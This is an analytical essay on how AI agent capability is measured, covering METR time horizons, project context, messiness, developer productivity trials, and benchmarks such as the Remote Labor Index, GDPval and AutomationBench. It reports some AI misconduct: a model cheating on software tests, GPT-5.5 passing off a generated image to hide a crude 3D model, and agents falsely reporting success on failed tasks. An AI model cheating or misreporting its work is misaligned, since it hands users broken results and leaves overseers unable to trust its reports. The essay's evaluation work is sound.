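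METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon depended on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. The estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*). The low figure counts cheating as failure, and the high one counts it as success (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*). METR considers neither reliable.

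The low figure is closer to what users care about, because they need programs that work. But it may understate the model's ability, because it counts cheating runs as failures, and an agent that cheated might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. METR also thinks the wording of the scaffold's prompts can affect how much a model cheats. Anyone making a claim about such a model needs to say how the judge treated cheating, because in this case that choice changed L by a factor of more than 20.

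### Whether better instructions would close the gap

METR wrote in the March study that better prompts and more effort to bring out the models' abilities would probably resolve many of the remaining problems, and it does not regard the rejected patches as proof of a lasting limit. Most of the faults are easy to fix individually. For example, if an agent forgets the documentation, a developer can tell it to write some.

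The difficulty is meeting all the requirements at once. If a submission has an 80% chance of meeting each of five independent requirements, it has only a 33% chance of meeting all five. At 95% each, the chance is 77%. Moderate improvements on every requirement could therefore raise acceptance rates quickly, while one persistent weakness would hold them down. Newer models seem to improve in this way. METR found that most of the progress between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

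The evidence on instructions is less encouraging. METR spent a few hours refining its prompt for the 2025 study, mainly the parts about testing and version control, but all four passing submissions still had too few tests. FrontierCode's prompts include each project's rules for testing, formatting and style, yet Opus 4.8 scored about 52% overall. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that pull requests made with agents are less likely than human ones to change or delete existing tests. It recommends that developers explicitly ask agents to do this, but that recommendation has not been tested.

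Written rules also can't cover everything a maintainer expects. Cognition gives the example of a user whose prompt mentions a bug in one part of the code when a parallel part has the same bug. The user could mention both, but only after finding the second one, which is much of the work. Detailed enough instructions would probably close most of the gap by moving that work from the agent to the person writing them. Success with such instructions would support a narrower claim about autonomy than success with a one-line request.

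A more direct test would show agents the maintainers' comments, let them revise their patches, and have the same maintainers review the results. Neither METR study did this. Until someone does, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from a lack of ability and how much from allowing only one attempt.

The size of the gap also depends on who has to accept the work. The commenter on METR's study merges everything an agent writes for a one-person project and deals with problems as they arise. METR considered whether tidy code and documentation will matter less once AI systems do most of the maintenance, but thought this somewhat unlikely because both become more useful as projects grow. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) supports that view. It has agents repeatedly extend their own code and found that quality problems accumulate, so code that is good enough for a short project may not be for a long one.

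## Tasks that need no prior knowledge of a project

A maintainer who reviews a patch often knows things that are in neither the code nor the bug report, such as why the project kept an awkward function or which users would complain if it changed. Kwa and colleagues call this "context", meaning information that experienced employees use in a task but that the instructions leave out and most outside experts lack. With it, a maintainer may guess a bug's cause from earlier bugs in the same package, find the faulty line quickly, and know whether the organization would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

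Context matters outside software too. In May 2025, Epoch AI asked why AI systems with hour-long time horizons had automated so little hour-long work, noting that most emails take less than an hour to write. Lack of context is probably part of the answer. A manager who sat through last month's dispute with a supplier can answer the supplier's complaint in two minutes, while a stranger would first have to find out what happened.

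### Why tests leave context out

Test designers remove context so that people and agents start with the same knowledge of the project. If a task depended on knowing a particular codebase, its measured length would depend on whether METR had timed the code's author or someone new to it, and the agent would always be new to it. METR therefore makes its tasks self-contained. This is also more practical, because somebody has to finish each task within a time limit and learning a real project can take weeks.

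People still need some time to get oriented in these tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a substantial part of the time reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer.

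Because the tasks need no prior knowledge of a project, the hours on METR's chart measure how long a newcomer would take. METR describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could complete in two hours. It adds that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do eight hours of an experienced professional's daily work.

### Newcomers and insiders on the same work

Kwa and colleagues made a small comparison to see how much context matters. They took five recent issues from one of METR's code repositories and split one in two, which gave six tasks. METR's staff had needed to do this work anyway, and the models could not have seen it in training. The researchers recorded how long the regular maintainers took, had outside contractors attempt four of the tasks, and ran three models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1.

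People scored the solutions as they would a pull request. A solution got 1 if it could be merged unchanged, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it was fundamentally wrong.

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that crashes | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 | 0.875 |
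| Reweight runs in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 5.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| One half of the divided issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 | 0 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The lowest ratio somewhat understates the gap, because that contractor's solution still needed changes after almost two hours. Context also helped people judge the work. Different maintainers' scores for the same solutions correlated at about 0.9, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for contractors, and maintainers took less than half as long to score each solution.

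The models did worse than the maintainers' times predicted, but about as well as the contractors' times predicted. For example, o1 had a 50% horizon of about 39 minutes, so the commenting task, which took a maintainer five minutes, should have been easy for it. Yet the models failed that task in all of about 30 runs. Kwa and colleagues infer that time horizons may correspond better to the labor of a person with little context than to that of a maintainer. This is plausible, but so few tasks give it only weak support.

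Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours. If newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders, as in METR's repository, a job that takes a newcomer ten hours would take an insider between 33 minutes and 2 hours. Giving the job to the agent would save at most two hours of an insider's time, or ten hours of a newcomer's paid time if no insider were available.

These ratios probably shouldn't apply to every long task, however. In the table, the contractors' extra time is fairly constant, at 64 to 93 minutes, even though one task took the maintainer four times as long as the others. This is what one would expect if newcomers mainly pay an entry cost, c, for learning their way around:

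newcomer's time = insider's time + c.

With c at 80 minutes, a job that takes an insider five minutes takes a newcomer 17 times as long, but one that takes an insider 8 hours and 40 minutes takes a newcomer only ten hours. A little evidence from SWE-bench Verified fits this pattern. Annotators had estimated how long its problems would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four problems estimated at under 15 minutes. On two problems estimated at one to four hours, they took two to three hours, about as predicted.

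Newcomers are also likely to need much more time to learn a large or poorly documented project. If an insider could do the ten-hour job in half an hour, the newcomer would have to spend nine and a half hours learning. That seems realistic for a small change deep inside an old system, but not for writing a large new component. The range of 30 minutes to 2 hours is therefore best read as an example of what can happen when newcomers spend most of their time learning the project.

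The essay *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* draws a stronger conclusion from the comparison, that METR is measuring the wrong thing because most software development needs a lot of context. This goes too far, because companies also hire freelancers and start new projects, and for that work the newcomer's time is the right comparison. But the criticism is fair when someone uses a time horizon to predict how much of an experienced team's work an agent could take over.

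### Messier tasks

Lack of context is only one way test tasks differ from ordinary work. In its January 2026 note, METR lists it separately from poorly defined goals and messiness. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure messiness in the March 2025 paper, using 16 yes-or-no factors that they expected to make real work harder for AI. These include whether the environment changes while the agent works, whether an early mistake could permanently lower the score, whether the agent lacks a ready way to check its answer, and whether it must coordinate with others in real time.

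Two contractors and a researcher labeled the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, but not the very short tasks, for 16 messiness factors. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present. The researchers compared each task's success rate with the rate its length alone would predict. Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. If agents completed 60% of tasks of a certain length and average messiness, one would expect them to complete about 36% of equally long tasks that were three points messier.

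The rate of improvement was similar for messier and cleaner tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates in both groups rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. The messier group started lower and showed no sign of a plateau.

Kwa and colleagues warn that they chose the factors partly because they thought current models would struggle with them, which may exaggerate the effect. One of their experiments also shows how hard it is to predict what will trouble an agent. They took a task of finding a fact in a collection of documents, scrambled the file and folder names, and removed the report's name from the question. Human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report," found nothing because the document was called "ARA report," and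 guessed. Without that phrase, it searched more widely. This was one task with about a hundred runs, so chance may account for some of the improvement.

Witkin uses the messiness factors to question how realistic METR's tasks are, and the scores support the objection. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper, a fairly ordinary piece of professional work, would score between 9 and 15, higher than any of the test tasks.

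The linear trend can't be extended to tasks messier than those in the suite. If each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points, a task scoring 12 would have a success rate about 70 points below that of an average task of the same length, often putting it below zero. The relationship must change somewhere above a messiness score of 8, and the data don't show how. The parallel improvement is good evidence that progress was not confined to the cleanest tasks, but weak evidence about work messier than anything in the suite. None of the 16 messiness factors measures prior knowledge of a project, so adjusting for messiness would not remove the gap between newcomers and insiders.

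### A trial with experienced developers

The best-known study of AI on high-context work measured whether AI tools made people faster, not whether agents could work alone. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

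The developers listed real issues they wanted to resolve and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade the use of AI for each issue. Because the developers had defined the issues beforehand, they couldn't make AI look better by splitting one into several smaller ones. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

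Across 246 issues, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

Context seems to explain part of the slowdown, which was larger on issues where developers had more experience with the type of task or needed less outside documentation. Developers complained that the AI behaved like a new contributor who edited the wrong places. One said that a particular line had to stay for compatibility with older versions, but that the model did not recognize this because it lacked information about the data the code would receive. In contrast, a developer using a Git feature for the first time estimated that AI had saved three hours. Becker and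 colleagues call the evidence on familiarity moderate, and also found signs that large codebases and unreliable AI output contributed to the slowdown.

The 19% figure is out of date because it describes tools from February to June 2025. METR began a second trial that August. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they no longer trusted the method. The trial had 57 developers, including 10 from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced completion time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimate was a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

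Both intervals are consistent with no effect, but METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger than the estimates. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

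An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers' expectations therefore seem somewhat informative about where AI helps. But the tasks they withheld may have been more extreme than any they submitted, so the speedup on those tasks could be higher than 12%.

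More recent evidence avoids the problem of missing tasks but has other weaknesses. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed and a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. METR's staff, who knew how far developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. I expect bias in the same direction elsewhere in the survey, though its size is unknown.

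METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on November 30, describes a pilot in which participants each had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight. This 1.8-fold speedup is substantial for two models released in the same year. Because METR assigned the task, participants could not withhold the tasks best suited to AI. But giving everyone the same task also removes most of the advantage of knowing one's own project, so the pilot provides little evidence about the setting of the original trial.

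### Why the trial and the benchmarks can both be right

A benchmark shows how often an agent succeeds from complete instructions. The trial shows whether an insider saves time, which also depends on how fast the insider already is. Suppose a developer spends time c on instructing the agent and reviewing its work, and does the whole job by hand if the agent fails. If the job takes the developer time T alone and the agent succeeds with probability p, the average time with the agent is

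c + (1 − p) · T.

Using the agent saves time only if its success rate, p, is greater than c/T, where c is the time a person spends on the agent and T is the time they would need to do the task themselves. Suppose an agent succeeds 40% of the time and needs 30 minutes of a person's attention. An insider who could do the job in an hour would spend 66 minutes on average with the agent, which is 10% slower. A newcomer who needed five hours would spend 3.5 hours on average, a saving of 30%. The calculation is simplified, since a newcomer would probably take longer to review the work and a failed attempt may still contain something useful.

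The trial also held the work to a higher standard than most benchmarks, because developers had to satisfy their projects' reviewers. Reviewing can also limit a whole company's gains. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose more than software output. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, involved more comments and led to revisions more often. If the people who know the project best do most of the reviewing, their time may limit output even when agents write code quickly.

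### Whether agents can acquire the context

An agent can read a codebase much faster than a person can, so it may avoid much of the extra time a newcomer needs. METR's contractors had to ask what one of the repository's tools was, while the models already knew the tools and techniques. On the crashing plot and the divided issue, which took contractors well over an hour, o1 earned most of the available points despite its 39-minute horizon. In the productivity trial, one developer reported that Cursor had found a useful test function in the project that the developer hadn't known about.

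SWE-bench Verified also supports the optimistic view, since its problems come from large, mature projects and the best models solve most of them. But models have seen public projects in training, which gives them a head start they don't have on a company's private code.

An agent can learn by reading only what someone has written down. The compatibility requirement the developer described might be in an old email or a meeting note, or only three colleagues might remember it. On LessWrong, Albanie used the term "context overhang" for information that people do not yet put into a model's input but probably soon will. If companies recorded more decisions and gave agents access to the records, agents might improve at high-context work without a change in the underlying model.

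Albanie predicted that this would help produce a sharp rise in time horizons, and according to a later note, METR's results for o3 confirmed the prediction. The results confirmed the rise but not this explanation for it, because METR's tasks already included the necessary information.

Kwa and colleagues suggest that agents may eventually acquire context as employees do. New hires often begin to contribute after about a month, so an agent that could handle a month-long task might learn a project during the task. It would have to notice what it doesn't know. The models of 2024 and early 2025 were poor at this, and often guessed how an unfamiliar interface worked instead of reading its documentation in a local file. Later models are much better at long tasks, but success on self-contained tasks doesn't show whether they ask colleagues the right questions or remember the answers months later.

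A direct test would give an agent the same private issues three times: with only the code, with the project's written records, and with a maintainer available to answer questions. Maintainers would score the results without knowing which condition produced them. If the records alone brought the agent close to a maintainer's performance, its lack of context could mostly be fixed by giving it access to those records. If only talking to a maintainer helped, the agent would still depend on the people whose work it was supposed to take over.

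## Text interfaces compared with screens, people and the physical world

Even an agent that has read every record of a project needs a way to act on what it has learned. In most of the tests described so far, the agent acts by typing commands into a terminal. Much other work requires using a graphical screen, talking with people or handling physical objects, and success in a terminal doesn't guarantee success at these tasks.

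### Why a terminal suits a language model

A terminal takes and returns text, which is what a language model reads and writes. To add the year to the names of 200 invoice files, an agent can write one command that renames them all in under a second. The command does the same thing every time, so the agent can test it on a copy of the folder first and reuse it next month. If the folder is locked, the terminal returns "permission denied," a phrase the model has seen many times in training.

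To open a file on a screen, an agent has to find it in a screenshot, work out its coordinates, click, and take another screenshot to see what happened. A click that lands a few pixels off may open the wrong file, with no error message to alert the agent to the mistake.

A typed conversation with several people is also text, but it lacks the terminal's other advantages. People reply late, contradict one another and leave out what they assume everyone knows, and the agent can't restart the conversation with a better opening question. Mistakes in physical work are even harder to detect and undo. A robot that crushes a paper cup gets no error message, only different camera and sensor readings, and it can't restore the cup.

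### The 2025 comparison across domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested whether the growth in time horizons on software tasks also held in other domains. METR used nine existing benchmarks with public scores and some estimate of how long the tasks take people, and ran almost no new experiments. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed that success falls with task length about as steeply as on its own suite, and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually gave a result within 25% of the full method's.

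| Domain | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through websites or a screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving (Tesla's system) | not comparable | about 20 months |

A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or just under two years at four months per doubling. This matches METR's description of computer use as about two years behind the other fields.

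The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of failures on its benchmark, where agents work from images of a screen, to inaccurate mouse clicks. But time horizons were also short on WebArena, where the agent gets a web page's underlying structure as text, so inaccurate clicks can't fully explain the short horizons. Navigating an unfamiliar website may be difficult in itself.

METR warned that individual results were noisy, particularly for OSWorld, and that it covered few domains with short horizons. It also expected every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same field. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly don't cover.

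The levels in the table are out of date. In 2025, Epoch AI put the best systems at a little over 40% on OSWorld, compared with about 73% for people, who took a median of 112 seconds per task. If the time horizon on screen tasks was about two minutes in March 2025 and kept doubling every four months, it would have reached about an hour by November 2026. This is an extrapolation, and OSWorld could hardly confirm it, because an agent with a one-hour horizon would pass nearly all of its two-minute tasks.

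In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which tested agents on longer projects, still described operating professional applications as agents' weakest skill. Its agents could take screenshots, click and type in more than 30 programs, including video editing and 3D design software. But they could also use the command line, so their scores don't isolate their skill with a screen.

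### Robots and people

AI control of robots improved rapidly in late 2026. In the RoboDojo benchmark, an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for the version released two months earlier (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8% (Hinchcliffe, 2026, *The Looming Labor Cliff*).

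*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots. A video accompanying Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows it directing physical robots as they solve a puzzle cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw a picture. Anthropic says the model can do robotics tasks it was never explicitly trained on, so some of the skill seems to transfer from other training.

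A simulation can reset the table after every failed attempt, so the 64.9% doesn't account for the damage of broken objects. The video shows that the physical tasks are possible but gives no success rate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that robots struggled in unstructured environments. The main exception was autonomous vehicles, which were already in use on a mass scale even though Tesla's system had improved slowly in METR's data. One product's slow improvement is therefore a poor guide to when a whole field becomes useful.

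There is much less evidence about work with other people. METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, partly because of the need to interact with others. The broadest test of freelance work, the Remote Labor Index, leaves out projects that involve direct contact with clients, such as tutoring and customer service.

### Finished work judged by people

The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed, each with the original instructions, input files and finished work. The projects include architectural plans, animations, music and data analysis. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects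 on which the majority says yes. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers more conventional office work, with tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and two unlabeled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a professional. The expert ranks them, which gives the model a win, a tie or a loss.

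GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, did very well on GDPval but very badly on the Remote Labor Index. The GDPval score in this table comes from *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025).

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 freelance projects, many in design, video or audio | 1,320 tasks producing documents, spreadsheets, slides and similar work |
| Average human time | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) | 7 hours |
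| Comparison | AI's work against a known human reference | two unlabeled pieces of work |
| Score for GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 70.9% |

The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as projects take humans longer, so project length probably doesn't explain the gap between the two benchmarks. Both compare the AI with a professional, so a stricter standard is unlikely to explain most of a gap this large. Blind grading may help the AI somewhat if evaluators are prejudiced against work they know a machine made.

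The kind of work is a more likely explanation. An agent can make a spreadsheet or a slide deck by writing code, but it has to watch an animation and listen to the soundtrack to judge the result. Projects on the Remote Labor Index also often need several files that fit together. Scale AI found poor quality in 45.6% of early agents' failures, incomplete work in 35.7%, and inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one 3D view to the next, in 14.8%.

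A model can do worse when its output is plain text, though. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of GDPval comparisons when the result was plain text, against 45% for Excel files and 48% for PowerPoint. Perhaps neat formatting impressed the graders, or the professionals were harder to beat on tasks that consisted only of writing. Either way, the format of the finished work is separate from the interface the agent uses to make it.

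Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly since its release, when the best agent scored 2.5%. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Hinchcliffe reports that in November Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. Vonk gives 17.9% for Fable 5.1, so the update to 5.2 more than doubled the score.

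Part of the rise up to mid-2026 may have come from larger budgets and better scaffolds. The first agents could spend up to $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety later allowed $50 ($150 for Fable 5) and up to 24 hours. It also added a second agent to criticize the work as a demanding client would, because the working agents tended to overrate their own output.

The center tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge calibrated to match their pass rate on older models. On newer models, the judge was far too generous, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude, untextured 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it to notice the deception, and the AI judge could not do this reliably. It still ranked the AI models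 in nearly the right order.

The newest scores for GDPval tasks are hard to compare with the 70.9% because Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* uses Elo ratings, which rank models by how often they beat one another. Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, nine ahead of the next model, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 51% of direct comparisons. Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5.5 still has an edge over Fable 5.2 on this test, although Fable 5.2 scores almost twice as high on the Remote Labor Index, so the two benchmarks evidently measure different abilities.

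A high score on either would still leave much of a job untested, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on recurring tasks from their own organization, for which the models had to gather context themselves. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested six models, including newer ones, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

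### When length and price do not predict difficulty

Time horizons depend on tasks being harder for AI when they take people longer. This assumption is reasonable for METR's software tasks, but it fails on the Remote Labor Index, where success rates stay flat or rise slightly as human time increases. Current models need only minutes to produce some digital art or code that would take a person hours, yet they can't reliably transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

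Even within software, a job's price can fail to predict whether an AI will succeed at it. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark (2025) consists of freelance programming jobs with known prices. METR found in its cross-domain study that the success of OpenAI's o1 on these jobs was not significantly correlated with their price range. This surprised METR because the jobs seemed similar to those in other software benchmarks. Price should also be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours. In January 2026, Kwa wrote in the note for METR that he still didn't know the reason.

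Clients may be paying for things other than difficulty. A shop whose payment page is broken may pay $1,000 for a one-line repair, while a hobbyist offers $100 for a week of work. The missing correlation between price and success was found for only one model and could partly reflect noise. But it still makes a claim such as "AI can do $1,000 jobs" unsafe, because the model may do no better on cheaper jobs. METR suggests reporting the share of the total money earned, or a plain average, instead of a "task value horizon."

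A time horizon is misleading when task length has little effect on success, because small changes in the score then produce very large changes in the horizon. If an agent completes 55% of one-hour tasks and an improved version completes 60%, the change in the horizon depends on b, the slope of METR's curve.

| Slope b | Horizon at 55% success | Horizon at 60% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57, as for GPT-5 on METR's tasks | 1.3 hours | 1.6 hours |
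| 0.05, almost flat | 16 hours | 276 hours |

METR found that success rates on video benchmarks fall only slightly as the videos get longer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would not fall to 50% until videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. METR suspects that questions about long videos take few extra steps to answer, since the questions themselves are the same length, and it excluded benchmarks with very shallow slopes from its main analysis. For such work, a success rate on a described set of tasks is more informative than the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

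### Turning office work into text

Much office work happens on screens only because people need screens. Gmail, Google Sheets, Slack and Salesforce all have programming interfaces that let other software read and change their contents. An agent can use these to find a late invoice, update the customer's record and send a reminder without clicking anything. When a company gives its agents access to such an interface, it turns a screen task into a text task without changing the underlying work.

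AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests this kind of work in simulated versions of such applications. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ran 657 of its tasks, which covered 40 applications and departments including finance, sales and support. Claude Fable 5 did best, completing 48.6% of the objectives without breaking a rule. In a comparison Anthropic published in November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% on AutomationBench and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The two sets of results may use different scoring rules, so they don't establish a trend.

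These scores are much lower than a terminal's advantages might suggest. Agents often fail without detecting it. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* cites an analysis in which an Opus model wrongly reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and a Gemini model in 91%. A programming interface returns an error if a command is malformed, but not if a valid command sends a reminder to the wrong customer.

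Some work is easy to do through text but hard to check that way. OpenSCAD, one of the design programs available to agents on the Remote Labor Index, builds 3D objects from written code. In one project, agents had to redesign an engagement ring around a stone of a different shape. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models, but the Center for AI Safety still judged it unprofessional because of the crude, rounded prongs holding the stone. An agent could correct the prongs by changing a few lines of code, but it would first have to look at the ring to see that they were wrong.

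## Delegated research work and tasks that need judgment

Most of the tests so far use tasks that someone selected and packaged for an AI. AI companies also have records of the work their staff give to agents every day. This work happens in private code, with instructions that a busy colleague typed, and often with no checker. OpenAI and Google published success rates from such records in late 2026, so readers can compare test results with ordinary work at the companies that know the agents best.

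### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how often agents finish the tasks that the company's researchers delegate to them, without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results for two ranges of task length:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
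|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work also made a large difference. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model for its users. One likely reason is the difference in feedback, since a crashed training run leaves an error in its log, while inference code can return the right answers and still be too slow under heavy use.

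OpenAI had described how it estimates success two months earlier, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI classifier examined researchers' sessions with agents for evidence of how each task had turned out. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with uncertain outcomes. A LessWrong comment on the post quotes the sampling rule, a random 2% of conversations from January to July. The November figures probably come from a similar procedure.

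Leaving out uncertain outcomes could change the success rate substantially. Suppose the classifier examines 100 tasks, can't determine the outcome of 40, and finds 28 successes among the other 60. The published rate would be 47%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 28% to 68%. Tasks with a visible outcome, such as a script that either runs or crashes, are probably also easier for agents, so the omission may make agents look better. But a satisfied researcher may just take the result and close the session, which would leave some successes out.

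Counting only unassisted successes also makes a large difference. In the September data, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks. Some of those interventions must have rescued a failing run. In other cases, the researcher may only have changed their mind about what they wanted, and the agent might have finished the original task alone. The unassisted rate is the right one for a claim about autonomy, but it is well below the share of tasks on which agents were useful.

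OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern," a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement is consistent with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day, because the definition allows human direction and sets no minimum success rate.

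### How much the choice of tasks explains

Between March and October, the success rate doubled on the shorter tasks and almost tripled on the longer ones. Better models are an obvious explanation, but The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks also changed and that researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate.

The mix of delegated tasks can have a large effect on the overall success rate. Suppose researchers delegate only inference coding, where agents succeed 25% of the time, and the monitoring of training runs, where they succeed 79% of the time. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall rate rises from 30% to 47%, even if the agents get no better at either task.

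The September data suggest that a shift of this kind took place. In January, research and infrastructure code was the largest category of agent work, measured by how much text the agents produced. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and run monitoring, though high-level planning was still a minimal share. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would have lowered success rates. The published data do not show which effect was larger.

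The agents also used more resources. In mid-August, the median researcher's daily use of agents cost a little over $600 at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. In October it was $2,400, and the heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. Researchers were running more agents at once, so spending per task may have risen much less. Still, some of the improvement could have come from longer or repeated attempts.

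Giving the March and October agents the same sample of old requests would separate the effect of better models from the effect of better delegation. This would take a lot of work, because someone would have to restore the code and data as they were on the day of each request, but OpenAI is one of the few organizations that could do it.

Researchers evidently find the agents valuable at these success rates. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. More than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day. Someone who delegates four three-hour tasks and gets two back finished saves about six hours, minus the time spent writing instructions and recognizing the two failures.

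### Internal time horizons

Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's success rates gives rough time horizons. The curve passes through one point for each of the two ranges of task lengths, placed at the range's geometric midpoint (2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at 2.8 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success at 5.7 hours | 13% | 35% |
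| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

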